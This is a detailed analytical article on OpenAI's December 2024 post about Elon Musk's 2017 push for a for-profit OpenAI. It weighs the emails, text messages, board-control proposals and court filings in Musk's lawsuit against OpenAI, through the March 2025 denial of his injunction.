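# OpenAI's December 2024 post "Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit" and the dispute over its documents

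## The lawsuit that OpenAI was answering

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* on its website on 13 December 2024. The post is a timeline with emails, text messages and a company registration attached. OpenAI published it to show that Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX and one of OpenAI's founders, had himself wanted in 2017 to turn the organisation into a for-profit company under his control. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for abandoning its charitable mission. Two weeks earlier, he had asked a federal court in Oakland, California, for a preliminary injunction, which would block OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit until the court decided the case.

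OpenAI answered Musk publicly with the post and, on the same Friday, in court with a brief that dismissed his request for an injunction as "just another evidence-free effort to harass a competitor", as Berg reported in *OpenAI Slams Musk's 'Evidence-Free' Bid To Block For-Profit* (2024). Musk had started a rival AI company, xAI, in 2023, and OpenAI made the same complaint in the post, saying that he "should be competing in the marketplace rather than the courtroom". The judge refused the injunction in March 2025, and in May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late.

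### The founders and the money

OpenAI began as an attempt to get ahead of Google, which had bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014 despite Musk's efforts to stop the sale. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup funder Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that someone other than Google should build advanced AI first. He suggested that "the tech belongs to the world via some sort of nonprofit". The founders incorporated OpenAI, Inc. in Delaware on 8 December 2015 and announced it three days later, with Musk and Altman as co-chairs of the board. Greg Brockman came from the payments company Stripe to be chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, a researcher whom Musk had helped recruit from Google, became chief scientist. These four conducted the 2017 negotiations.

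Shivon Zilis had ties to both sides. She had advised OpenAI since 2016. OpenAI says she was "operating as a liaison between Elon and OpenAI" in 2017, when Brockman texted her after meetings with Musk and she told him what Musk wanted. She later sat on OpenAI's board. She is also an executive at Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company, and she and Musk have children together, which became public in 2022. She joined his lawsuit as a plaintiff in November 2024, so she was suing OpenAI when it published her old text messages a month later. She was no longer a plaintiff when Musk and xAI filed the *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) the following May.

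Musk and OpenAI give similar figures for how much he donated. The *Verified First Amended Complaint* (2024), the expanded version of the suit that he filed in November 2024, puts the total at more than $44 million in cash: over $15 million in 2016, nearly $20 million in 2017, and further payments until September 2020, two and a half years after he left the board. It says he also paid office rent and overheads, but gives no figure for them. OpenAI puts his donations at "less than $45M", compared with more than $90 million from other donors. Musk's lawyer told the court "about $45 million", according to Fortune (2025), which reports that he gave the money between the founding and 2018. That end date conflicts with the payments in the complaint, but the three figures are clearly the same sum, rounded differently. Later coverage of the case gives a lower figure of $38 million. An earlier cut-off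 date or a different treatment of some payments could explain the $6 million difference, but it is not clear which does.

All of these figures are far below the $1 billion that OpenAI had announced as its initial funding, at Musk's urging. When OpenAI (2025) countersued Musk, its lawyers described the billion as his personal pledge and said that he never met it. In a 2015 email, he had offered to "cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide". Everyone else provided about $90 million, so his offer, taken literally, would have committed him to nearly all of the billion.

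### Four kinds of organisation

A nonprofit corporation has no owners or shareholders, and nobody may take out its profits. Under OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, the corporation is "not organized for the private gain of any person", and its property is "irrevocably dedicated" to its charitable purposes. The certificate also commits OpenAI to open-sourcing its technology for the public benefit, though only "when applicable".

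A C corp is an ordinary American company. Shareholders own it, and whoever holds most of the voting shares can usually choose the board. A public benefit corporation (PBC), which the founders call a "B-corp" in their messages, also has shareholders and profits, but its charter commits it to a stated public purpose. Musk set up xAI as a PBC under Nevada law.

In March 2019 OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a company with a capped-profit form that OpenAI had devised for itself. The nonprofit governed the company, which could take investors' money but limited how much they could get back. Musk's lawyers believed that OpenAI meant to set the limit at 100 times the investment, which would matter only if the company became enormously valuable.

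By late 2024 OpenAI wanted to remove the cap. Later that December it announced a plan to turn its existing for-profit company into a Delaware PBC with ordinary stock, in a post that Understanding AI's *There may only be two people who can stop OpenAI's for-profit pivot* quotes. Strictly speaking, OpenAI proposed to convert the company underneath the charity, while Musk's lawyers wrote of converting the charity itself. They also asked the court to bar any transfer of the charity's assets, so that OpenAI could not achieve the same result by moving the valuable ones elsewhere.

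### The first suit and the March 2024 post

Musk first sued OpenAI on 29 February 2024 in a California state court. His lawyers asked the court to hold OpenAI to what they called its founding agreement. They wrote that OpenAI had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft, its main commercial partner, as quoted in Silicon Republic's *Musk names Microsoft as a defendant in amended OpenAI lawsuit*.

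OpenAI replied publicly within a week with *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024), a post of 5 March under the names of Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and two colleagues. It quoted from four email exchanges. In the earliest, from 2015, Musk urged the others to announce a far bigger sum than the $100 million they had in mind, "to avoid sounding hopeless". In another, Sutskever told him that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was fine not to share the science. Musk answered "Yup". In December 2018, ten months after leaving the board, Musk wrote that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it", which OpenAI quoted again in its December 2024 post.

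In the remaining email, from early February 2018, Musk forwarded Brockman and Sutskever a proposal that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow", meaning that the carmaker's revenue would pay for the research. As Business Insider pointed out, the idea came from an unnamed third party, but Musk called it "exactly right". He added that Tesla was the only path with any hope of matching Google, and that even then the chance was small.

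The passages OpenAI quoted are good evidence that Musk thought donations would never be enough, that he wanted Tesla to supply the money, and that he accepted some secrecy. They don't prove that he supported a for-profit OpenAI, although press coverage, such as Metz and Ghaffary's *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans* (2024), took them as proof. The March post also made a more damaging claim, that in late 2017 Musk had asked for majority equity, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive in a new for-profit, but OpenAI quoted no document to support it.

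OpenAI's lawyers said in a court filing that if the case reached discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over its documents, the evidence would show that Musk had supported a for-profit "to be controlled by Musk himself" and had dropped the project when he did not get his way. Fortune (2024) reported the filing on 12 March and interpreted it as a warning that more embarrassment would follow. OpenAI published such evidence in its December post.

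### The federal suit

Musk withdrew the state case in June 2024 (some reports say July), before it reached discovery, and did not say why. On 5 August he sued again in federal court, where the case was assigned to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. OpenAI asked her in October to dismiss it, and Musk filed the amended complaint on 14 November. The suit grew from 15 claims in 83 pages to 26 claims in 107 pages, according to Insurance Journal's *Musk Escalates Altman Legal Feud, Casting OpenAI as Monopolist* (2024). The claims now ranged from breach of contract and fraud to antitrust and racketeering. The amended complaint added Zilis and xAI as plaintiffs. It also added Microsoft and Reid Hoffman, a Microsoft director who had also sat on OpenAI's board, as defendants.

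OpenAI called this Musk's "third attempt in less than a year to reframe his claims". After he requested an injunction, OpenAI raised the count to four. That total is correct only if the injunction motion of 29 November was a reframing, and the motion added no claims. It asked the judge to act early on some of the claims already before her.

Musk's lawyers had attached old emails to the amended complaint, including Altman's 2015 proposals, the Tesla email and the exchange that ended the September 2017 negotiations. They also filed Musk's rejection of a January 2018 plan to raise money by selling a new cryptocurrency (an "ICO"). These filings made part of the 2017 story public a month before OpenAI's December release.

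### Musk's case for an injunction

In the *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2024), Musk's lawyers, Marc Toberoff and Jaymie Parkkinen, asked the court to stop OpenAI from asking its investors not to fund rivals such as xAI. They also asked it to stop OpenAI and Microsoft from sharing directors or profiting from what shared directors had learned. OpenAI would have to halt its conversion and would be barred from transferring its material assets, including intellectual property. The lawyers also wanted to bar it from doing business with companies in which Altman or another defendant had a material financial interest.

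To get such an order, a plaintiff must show that he is likely to win at trial, that without the order he is likely to suffer harm that a later judgment could not repair, that the balance of hardship favours him, and that the order would serve the public interest. Federal courts in California also accept "serious questions" about the merits, a weaker showing than likely success, if the balance of hardship tips sharply in the plaintiff's favour. On irreparable harm, Toberoff and Parkkinen argued that a completed conversion would be hard to undo. They cited the collapse of Sunwest Management, a $1.2 billion business with only 1,200 investors, which took a court nearly ten years and $155 million in expenses to unwind.

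The claim that OpenAI betrayed its mission rests on the idea of a charitable trust. Such a trust arises when someone gives property intending it to serve a charitable purpose, and whoever then holds the property has a legal duty to use it for that purpose. The word "trust" need not appear, and the holder can be a corporation. The state attorney general is mainly responsible for enforcing these duties, so Musk also had to show that a donor may sue. His lawyers relied on a California case in which a foundation had given $1 million for a professorship at UCLA's medical school, on condition that the holder do a certain kind of research. The court let the foundation sue over the condition. They argued that Musk had likewise given on condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit, own the technology it developed, and develop safe AI in the open.

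The strongest version of Musk's factual argument begins with Altman coming to him in 2015 with a plan for a charity and promising that the foundation would own the technology. Musk gave his money, his name and his help with hiring on that understanding. In 2017 his partners wanted to turn the charity into a company. On 20 September he told them to do that on their own or "continue with OpenAI as a non-profit", and said he would pay nothing more until they had made "a firm commitment to stay". Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!", and Brockman gave a similar assurance. Musk then donated at least another $10.275 million. Seven years later, according to the motion, most of the charity's staff and intellectual property had gone to for-profit companies, Microsoft had an exclusive licence to the technology, and investors valued OpenAI as a whole at $157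 billion.

This version helps Musk because it could hold even if he had not always opposed a for-profit. It requires only that by late September 2017 he had put the choice to the others, that they had chosen the nonprofit, and that he paid in reliance on their answer. Emails about what he wanted in August would not refute that.

The argument's weak point is the answer that Toberoff and Parkkinen call a "firm commitment". Enthusiasm for a structure is not obviously a promise to keep it permanently, and Musk was asking for a commitment to stay, which may have meant only that his partners should not leave to found a startup. The interpretation matters a great deal. *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, a pseudonymous post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that if there was no trust, there was no breach of one.

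A judge deciding what those few lines meant would want to know what came before them, but Musk's lawyers said little about it. They said it was Altman and Brockman who wanted the for-profit and "pressed Musk to agree", and that Musk had "briefly toyed" with using Tesla to fund OpenAI. In the amended complaint, they summarized the rest of the negotiation, which took six weeks by OpenAI's account, as "after some back and forth".

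## What the December post published and what each document shows

OpenAI's account of those six weeks relies on documents that it chose itself. The post is chronological, running from November 2015 to March 2023. Under most headings, OpenAI describes an event in a sentence or two and then prints the related emails or text messages. Some of these were already public, including the emails that ended the 2017 talks, which Transformer covered in *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. The most important new documents, from the summer and autumn of 2017, were text messages between Brockman and Zilis, Musk's plan for a board of directors, and the registration of a company. Axios cautioned the same day, in *OpenAI hits back at Elon Musk's lawsuit in court filing*, that the emails appeared "without full context". Exhibits from the 2026 trial have since supplied some of that context.

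### Doubts about the nonprofit

On 20 November 2015, three weeks before the launch, Altman proposed to Musk that the new lab be a Delaware nonprofit called YC AI, after Y Combinator. Musk replied that it should be independent of YC and that it was "probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit". He thought that giving staff a salary from the nonprofit and stock from YC "muddies the alignment of incentives". OpenAI's heading correctly says that Musk "questioned" the nonprofit, but when OpenAI quotes the email in its own text, it omits the sentence explaining this objection.

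Musk doesn't seem to have pressed for a C corp. In another email that November, he suggested an "independent, pure play 501c3" (a tax-exempt charity) and said any surplus revenue should go into its reserves. That email is among the trial exhibits in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). He probably wrote it two days after the C corp email, because he mentions a call with Brockman, and Brockman wrote to him about a call on 22 November. So Musk was open to a for-profit from the start, but he was probably arguing for a charity by the time the founders settled on one.

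OpenAI says it discovered in "early 2017" that it would need billions of dollars, although the emails it prints as evidence are from June and July. They show that Sutskever changed his mind about how much computing power mattered. In February 2016 he had told Musk that large computing clusters "play a less important role" than ideas. By 12 June 2017 he wanted ten times as many GPUs, the chips used to train AI systems, within a month or two. A month later he sent Musk and Brockman a plan to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible and from 55 staff to 200 by January 2020. He thought AGI could ultimately be built with "less than $10B in hardware".

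Sutskever estimated that the 5,000 GPUs would cost no more than $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year. The total was well short of billions, and less than Musk donated in 2017. Sutskever wrote that the plan would "ultimately require large amounts of capital" and that they should discuss the options, but he did not propose a company. He also wrote that in as little as four years there might be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", if someone had found the right algorithm. That expectation makes it easier to understand why four people argued so hard over control of a lab with 55 employees.

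OpenAI then claims that over the summer "we and Elon agreed" that a for-profit was the next step. The earliest evidence is a text that Brockman sent Zilis on the evening of 13 July, after he and Musk discussed a merger with Cerebras, a chip startup. Brockman wrote that Musk had called the nonprofit "def the right one early on, may not be the right one now", and that he and Sutskever agreed. The text is second-hand but good evidence, because Brockman wrote it on the day of the meeting, years before the lawsuit, to someone who was in close contact with Musk and could have corrected him. In the same text he reported that Musk was going to Sun Valley to ask someone for a donation, so Musk was still raising money for the nonprofit while he doubted it.

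On 21 July Musk forwarded a news article about China's AI plans and commented, "Maybe another reason to change course." The word "another" suggests that they had already discussed changing. Brockman answered with a path in three steps:

- a research nonprofit until the end of 2017
- a for-profit for research and hardware from 2018
- a government project at some unknown date

Musk replied that he had "a tentative game plan" and wanted to talk at the weekend, without accepting or rejecting the list. OpenAI's version blacks out the text after the list, so readers cannot tell what Brockman wrote next. Of the post's redactions, this one is the most likely to matter.

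On 11 August OpenAI's software beat top players in one-on-one matches of the video game Dota 2. Musk wrote that night that it was "time to make the next step for OpenAI" and called the win "the triggering event". He did not say what the step was. OpenAI repeats his phrase in its heading and says the step was "a for-profit".

The September documents show that OpenAI's claim that Musk agreed to a for-profit is correct, because by then he was negotiating over shares, which a nonprofit does not have. None of the earlier messages would be enough to establish this alone. Brockman and Sutskever also wanted a for-profit, and in the July messages Brockman was more definite about it than Sutskever.

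### The majority stake

OpenAI says that Musk then "demanded majority equity, absolute control, and to be CEO". To support the claim about equity, it prints a text conversation from 4 September in which, by its account, Zilis told Brockman that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable on his equity being between 50-60". This is again a second-hand report of what Musk wanted, and the word "sounded" makes it tentative.

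Later evidence supports the post's claim that Musk "demanded" a majority stake. In September 2017 Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's wealth, sent him a table of proposed shareholdings. The Verge reports that it gave Musk 51.20 percent and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11.01 percent each, and set shares aside for employees. PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial* reports that Musk also acknowledged at trial that he had at first sought a majority stake. But Birchall described the table as the one "that Ilya and Greg are proposing". Sutskever and Brockman may only have been writing down what Musk insisted on, but "demanded" doesn't convey that they were willing to put a majority for him in writing.

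According to OpenAI's post, Musk also said on a call that he didn't care about equity personally and just needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars. The post included no document to support this. OpenAI did not publish notes of a September 2017 call until January 2026, in *The truth Elon left out*.

OpenAI makes its claim about the chief executive's job in one line and gives no evidence beneath it, but an email that Brockman and Sutskever sent Musk on 20 September supports it. They wrote that he had said he needed to be CEO so that everyone would know he was in charge, although he had also said he hated being a CEO. Musk did not dispute this in his replies.

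### The board

Musk explained his plan for the board in an email to Sutskever and Brockman. OpenAI dates it to 12 September, though the printed header reads 12:40 AM on the 13th. In its summary, OpenAI quotes Musk's statement that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but omits the rest of the sentence, "but this will change quickly", which appears only in the full email further down the post. Zilis used the phrase "absolute control" in August, when she passed Brockman and Sutskever's questions on to Musk, and the two men used it themselves on 20 September. Musk does not use it in any message that OpenAI printed.

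The post also starts this exchange partway through, with Musk's reply, "Sounds good". According to The Verge, he was replying to an email in which Sutskever suggested three seats for Musk and one each for Altman, Brockman and himself. With three of six seats, Musk could have blocked any decision that needed a majority but could not have passed one alone. He asked for a fourth seat, which would have given him four of seven.

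Musk wanted the board to grow to 12 people, or more likely 16 if it "really ends up deciding the fate of the world". He would keep four seats. At 16, he wrote, that would give him 25 percent influence, the least he would be comfortable with. His condition for adding a director was that all but one of the existing directors agree.

| Directors on the board | Musk's seats | Musk's share of votes | Votes needed to add one more director |
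|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 57% | 6 |
| 8 | 4 | 50% | 7 |
| 12 | 4 | 33% | 11 |
| 16 | 4 | 25% | 15 |

Musk would have lost his outright majority as soon as an eighth director joined, so control could have changed quickly. But six of the seven directors had to approve that person, which means at least three of Musk's four appointees. Any two of the four could have kept the board at seven indefinitely by refusing. Nobody makes this point in the emails OpenAI published. It is an inference from Musk's rule, and it assumes that his appointees would have voted as he wished.

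The other founders had the same veto. Any two of them could have kept Musk's allies off the board, and because the rule also covered removals, Musk's side could not have used its four votes to remove the founders. But the arrangement favored Musk, because if each side blocked the other's candidates, the board would have stayed at seven members, with his side in the majority.

The need to raise money would have pushed Musk to add directors. He expected each new lead investor to get a board seat, so he could have refused new directors only by turning away investors or persuading them to do without a seat. He also wrote that he did not expect to fill his four seats immediately and that, in his experience, a single board vote almost never decides anything, so he does not seem to have been trying to trick anyone.

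Musk said at trial that he had intended his majority interest to dilute quickly as investors joined, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). Altman testified that Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but would not sign a contract saying so, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Altman was a defendant and had a strong interest in remembering it that way. But if his account is accurate, the refusal is worse for Musk than anything in the email, because a written date for giving up control would have solved the problem of the veto.

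### Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc.

OpenAI's most concrete evidence is the registration of a public benefit corporation, Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, In., on 15 September 2017, two or three days after the board email. OpenAI says Musk directed Birchall to create it "as the proposed future structure of OpenAI", and notes that its name resembles SpaceX's full name, Space Exploration Technologies Corporation. OpenAI also attached a franchise tax report, a routine company filing.

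The registration proves only that the company existed. The best evidence of what Musk meant to do with it is a text message that OpenAI did not include in the post. According to The Verge, Musk wrote to Zilis and others that September that it was time to start "creating the OpenAI B Corp, as I promised Greg and Ilya". He added that he had still not heard from Altman. The message confirms that the company was for OpenAI and that Musk wanted it created. It also shows that he was keeping a promise to two of the people who later accused him of trying to take over.

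OpenAI was therefore right to say that Musk "not only wanted, but actually created" a for-profit. But registering a company is quick and commits nobody to using it, and OpenAI published nothing to show that this one ever had staff, money or technology. The documents also don't explain what would have happened to the charity. In 2015 Musk had imagined a company with a nonprofit beside it, whereas Brockman's three steps read as if the company would replace the nonprofit. Musk's lawsuit is largely about what happens to a charity's property when a company takes over its work, and the registration doesn't help either side on that question.

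### Who ended the talks

OpenAI's heading for 20 September, "We rejected Elon's terms", simplifies the thread beneath it, which has the subject line "Honest Thoughts". Sutskever sent the first email at 2:08 PM on behalf of himself and Brockman. They wrote that they had been about to make their final commitment the day before when they realized they had "made a mistake". They said the structure under discussion gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and they worried that he would keep that control whatever he intended at the time. They thought it was a bad idea to choose a structure that would let him become a dictator if he chose to, when another structure could avoid that possibility.

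They clearly objected to the central term but did not break off the talks. They told Musk they would give up equity and personal control to work with him, and asked that all four founders meet that day.

Nine minutes later Musk sent the reply that his lawyers would later rely on, telling the others to leave or stay with the nonprofit and adding that "discussions are over". In a second message he said that this was not an ultimatum to accept the earlier terms, which were "no longer on the table". So the founders refused the terms as they stood, and Musk then ended the negotiation and withdrew the offer, but OpenAI's heading mentions only the founders' refusal. Musk had already lost patience once in late August, when Zilis sent him the founders' questions about control and he told her to "encourage them to go start a company". Around then he also agreed with Birchall to keep holding back his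 usual $5 million quarterly donation. The Verge lists both exchanges.

At trial, Musk said that the others "had gone back on what they had agreed on previously", according to Bloomberg. The email partly supports him. The senders said they had kept their concerns to themselves because they were afraid of losing him, and that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. But they had not yet made the final commitment, so Musk can fairly complain that they changed their minds late, but hardly that they broke a contract.

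They also wrote that they could not fully trust Altman's judgment and did not understand why the CEO title mattered so much to him. OpenAI published this passage in full while Altman was its chief executive, but quoted only the criticism of Musk in its own text.

The copy in the post differs from the one in Musk's court exhibit, which Internal Tech Emails reproduced in *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. The exhibit has the founders considering their final commitment "given the non-solicit agreement", while OpenAI's version has "(even the non-solicit agreement)". A non-solicit agreement is usually a promise not to recruit someone else's staff or clients. In OpenAI's version, the agreement seems to be part of what the founders were about to sign, while in the exhibit it is a reason or background for the commitment. It is unclear which wording Sutskever sent, but the objection to Musk's control is the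 same in both.

OpenAI's post also gives different times from the exhibit. It puts all three replies at 2:17 PM on 20 September, including Altman's line that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. In the exhibit, Musk's second message came at 3:08 PM and Altman's one-sentence reply at 9:17 the next morning, so Altman had a night to think about Musk's demand for a firm commitment.

### Tesla and the emails of 2018

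OpenAI writes in its timeline that in January 2018 Musk predicted certain failure "unless we merged into Tesla". In the 31 January email that OpenAI prints, Musk did write that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google", but the email does not support the claim that a merger was the only way out. He named two options, a major expansion of OpenAI and a major expansion of Tesla's AI work, "perhaps both simultaneously". Expanding OpenAI, he wrote, would need far more donations and a stronger board.

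The timeline fits better with the "cash cow" email that Musk sent the next day, though in that email he endorsed a proposal to "attach" OpenAI to Tesla, not to merge them. OpenAI says he proposed to "spin" OpenAI into Tesla with an immediate budget of $1 billion, but it attached no document showing this.

Brockman replied that night that the best future would come from "a major expansion of OpenAI". This was one of the two options Musk had just offered, though OpenAI quotes it as if Brockman were standing up to him. Brockman also listed what they must do to keep the moral high ground, beginning with "try our best to remain a non-profit". He reported some appetite for donations and a "very large appetite for investments", and said Altman was working on a new way to raise money. Four months after the talks collapsed, OpenAI's leaders were telling their largest donor that they hoped to stay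 a nonprofit while they looked for investors. OpenAI published the email to show Musk's pessimism, but the line about remaining a nonprofit is useful to his side.

OpenAI again offers only its own account of Musk's farewell meeting with staff on 20 February. It says he told the team to pursue the path they saw to raising billions a year, and said he would do advanced AI research at Tesla.

The two emails from December 2018 are weaker evidence than their place in the timeline suggests. On the 17th, Altman sent Musk a progress report that mentioned a deal to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft, and offered to discuss fundraising in person. Musk replied "Sounds good" and proposed an evening. He may have been approving the Microsoft deal or just agreeing to meet. The deal as Altman described it was for computing, not investment. On the 26th, Musk sent the "billions per year" email,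 which also gave OpenAI a 0 percent chance of being relevant without dramatic change and said that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough. He did not say where the billions should come from.

In that second email, Musk lamented that humanity's future was in the hands of someone whose name OpenAI blacked out. The Tech Emails Files shows that the name was Demis, meaning Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The link below the name led to a New York Times article about DeepMind's chess program, according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*. OpenAI left the same first name visible in the "Honest Thoughts" email, so its redactions were inconsistent, though this one makes no difference to the dispute with Musk.

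### The equity offers

OpenAI says that it sent Musk an advance copy of its March 2019 announcement of the capped-profit company, and that his only feedback was to ask OpenAI to make clear that he had "no financial interest in the for-profit arm". At the least, he knew about the for-profit arm nearly five years before he first sued.

OpenAI also says that it offered Musk equity "multiple times over the years" and that he declined. As evidence, it prints text messages between Altman and Zilis from 23 October 2022. Musk had just complained to Altman about OpenAI's $20 billion valuation and called it "a bait and switch". Altman asked Zilis whether Musk had turned down stock before, and she confirmed he had. Altman then wrote to Musk that "this feels bad", that OpenAI had offered him equity when it set up the capped-profit company, and that it would still be happy to give him some. Musk replied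 that he would be in San Francisco that week and suggested they talk. The messages show one offer that he declined and a second that he left open. They are reasonable evidence that by then he was not seeking a share of the profits, which fits his complaint about the mission at least as well as it fits OpenAI's story.

The timeline ends with xAI, which Musk formed on 9 March 2023. Thirteen days later he co-signed an open letter calling for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. OpenAI argues that the letter was a call for OpenAI alone to stop, since nobody else had a system at that level. This is an interpretation, because a pause would also have applied to any rival about to pass GPT-4. Having formed xAI, Musk had a competitor's motive in 2023, but that is not evidence of what he wanted in 2017.

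## How Musk's side, commentators and the court read the documents

Musk does not seem to have answered the December post directly, either at the time or later. He and xAI did not immediately respond to CNBC's request for comment (NBC Bay Area, *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk wanted for-profit structure in 2017*), and his lawyer did not immediately respond to reporters (The Star, *OpenAI fires back at Elon Musk bid to block for-profit conversion*, 2024). He had used X to answer OpenAI's March 2024 post, offering to drop the lawsuit if the company changed its name to "ClosedAI" (PC Gamer). He also kept attacking Altman in public, and by early December was calling him "Swindly Sam" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Elon Musk is ratcheting up his attacks on his old partner*, 2024).

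The best guide to how Musk's side reads the documents is the *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, which Toberoff and Parkkinen filed two weeks before the post. They argued that Musk had made clear how OpenAI must use his money "no later than September 20, 2017", the day he told the founders to either leave or stay with the nonprofit. They treated Altman's enthusiastic reply as a commitment.

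By his lawyers' figures, about three-quarters of what Musk gave came before that date. For those earlier gifts, his lawyers needed proof from 2015 and 2016 that he had attached the same condition.

In March 2025, Toberoff put the emphasis on Altman, saying he looked forward to a jury confirming that Altman took the donations "knowing full well they had to be used for the public's benefit" (O'Brien and Ortutay, *Federal judge denies Elon Musk’s request to block OpenAI for-profit conversion*, 2025). What Musk wanted in 2017 still matters to this argument, because if the main donor was himself proposing to own most of a for-profit successor, Altman had some reason to think the structure could change.

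### Whether wanting a for-profit defeats the claim

OpenAI's documents weaken the claim about Musk's early donations the most. He does not seem to have treated those donations as an obstacle when he negotiated for a majority of the shares in a for-profit. This makes the donations look like support for a project whose legal form the founders could change.

The argument is much weaker for the money Musk gave afterwards. Agreeing to renegotiate an arrangement does not mean giving it up if the talks fail, and Musk never agreed that the others could convert OpenAI without him. His motives were probably mixed, but he still insisted on a nonprofit, even if he did so because he had just lost a fight for control. For these gifts, the main question is whether Altman's one-line answer bound anyone.

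Geeta Kohli Tewari, a business law professor at Delaware Law School, also asked in Meyer's *Why Elon Musk may yet prevail* (2025) whether Altman's reply created a valid claim or was "an illusory promise", meaning one that does not bind the speaker to do anything. She was sceptical of Musk's position overall, and compared a donor to a parent who cannot control whether a grown child goes into social justice or investment banking. She said a donor cannot stop a nonprofit from converting without a binding contract. Musk's lawyers would dispute that, because their main theory was a charitable trust, which they argued does not require a contract under California law.

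### Press and forum commentary

Coverage of the December post mostly followed OpenAI's headline. Engadget's *OpenAI published more of Elon Musk’s emails* summed it up as showing that Musk wanted a for-profit "on his terms". The CNBC story carried by NBC Bay Area was more careful. It included Musk's statement that his initial control "will change quickly" and Brockman's hope that OpenAI would "try our best to remain a non-profit", both of which complicate OpenAI's account.

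CNBC also reported that Altman had told a conference on 4 December that OpenAI chose the capped-profit structure partly because Musk stopped funding it. In the post, OpenAI gave the cost of computing as the reason. Both could be true, since a lab that needs billions has a larger shortfall if its largest donor leaves. But Musk's lawyers say he kept donating until September 2020, so "stopped" is at best imprecise.

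Axios warned about missing context and noted, as one example, that the early emails about structure were also about whether OpenAI should be part of Y Combinator. This is a fair point about the 2015 C corp email, but it has no bearing on the 2017 negotiations.

The charge of hypocrisy seems to have come mainly from OpenAI. Reporters more often described the dispute as a fight for control. Ortutay and O'Brien (2025), in *Elon Musk says he will be irreparably harmed if OpenAI isn’t stopped*, traced it to "a 2017 internal power struggle". Their account fits the documents better than either party's version, because in September 2017 all the founders were discussing a company with shares and disagreed about who would run it.

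People who worry about the risks of advanced AI had been discussing the founders' emails online since November, when Musk's exhibits became public, so most of their comments are about the exhibits rather than the December post. The "Honest Thoughts" email appears in both. Several readers on one forum singled out the warning about an "AGI dictatorship" and the founders' doubts about why Altman wanted to be CEO. One of them thought Brockman and Sutskever had been right to worry about Altman. According to notes in the exhibits, Altman responded that he needed ten days away to decide how far he could trust them. This troubled the reader, who thought it made them feel at fault for raising a legitimate concern. That is a lot to infer from a short second-hand summary, and the reader admitted to judging with hindsight.

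Others on the forum discussed what the documents showed about the race to build AGI. One blamed the creation of a second serious competitor to DeepMind on poor communication, beginning with Musk's falling-out with Google's Larry Page over AI safety. Another doubted that better conversations would have helped, arguing that people like Musk and Altman tend to believe they can do the most important job better than anyone else. When the December post appeared, a reader noticed that the wording about the non-solicit agreement had changed.

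Some outsiders supported part of Musk's motion. Encode, an advocacy group, asked to file a brief backing only the part that sought to stop the restructuring, according to the title of its *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024). Newcomer's *A Key Fight for 2025* reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, backed the lawsuit through Encode during Christmas week. Someone can oppose the restructuring on the public's behalf without believing that Musk behaved well in 2017.

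### The hearing and the takeover bid

Judge Gonzalez Rogers heard the motion on 4 February 2025. She called the case "billionaires vs. billionaires" and said it was a "stretch" for Musk to claim irreparable harm, according to Ortutay and O'Brien. She also asked why he had given tens of millions of dollars without a written contract. Toberoff answered that Musk and Altman had been very close and that their relationship was "built on trust". She replied that it was "just a lot of money" to invest "on a handshake". But she also said, "It is plausible that what Mr. Musk is saying is true", and she expected him to testify.

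Six days later Musk and a group of investors offered $97.375 billion for all of OpenAI's assets. He said he wanted OpenAI to return to being "the open-source, safety-focused force for good it once was" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's board unanimously rejected the offer on 14 February. Meyer reports that Musk had said he would withdraw it if OpenAI gave up its conversion plans.

OpenAI's lawyers asked the judge to consider the offer letter. They argued that it contradicted Musk's claim that nobody should transfer the charity's assets, since he was apparently making an exception for himself. This is a stronger charge of inconsistency than anything in the 2017 emails, because Musk's injunction motion asked the court to bar the transfer of any material assets, while his bid would have required transferring all of them. His lawyers called the letter "entirely irrelevant". The best defence of the bid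 is that the charity would have received a large price, but his lawsuit was about keeping OpenAI a nonprofit, not about fair value.

### The ruling of 4 March 2025

Gonzalez Rogers denied the motion in full in *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). Three of Musk's four requests had little to do with the 2017 documents. She found that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the legal right to bring a claim, on shared directors and self-dealing. xAI, which had meanwhile raised over $11 billion, relied on three newspaper articles as evidence of the alleged boycott of rivals and could not produce a declaration from any investor.

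The remaining request, to stop the conversion, depended on whether Musk's donations had created a contract or a charitable trust. Nobody disputed that he had given more than $44 million, but no contract or gift document set out terms. Gonzalez Rogers listed seven emails or exchanges from 2015 to 2017 that Musk had submitted, along with his later posts on X. As she described them, most of the early messages concern OpenAI's purpose, not its legal form. In one, from April 2016, Musk wrote that no single company or person should control AI. The clearest exchange is from June 2015, when Altman described a nonprofit "for the good of the world" and Musk answered "Agree on all."

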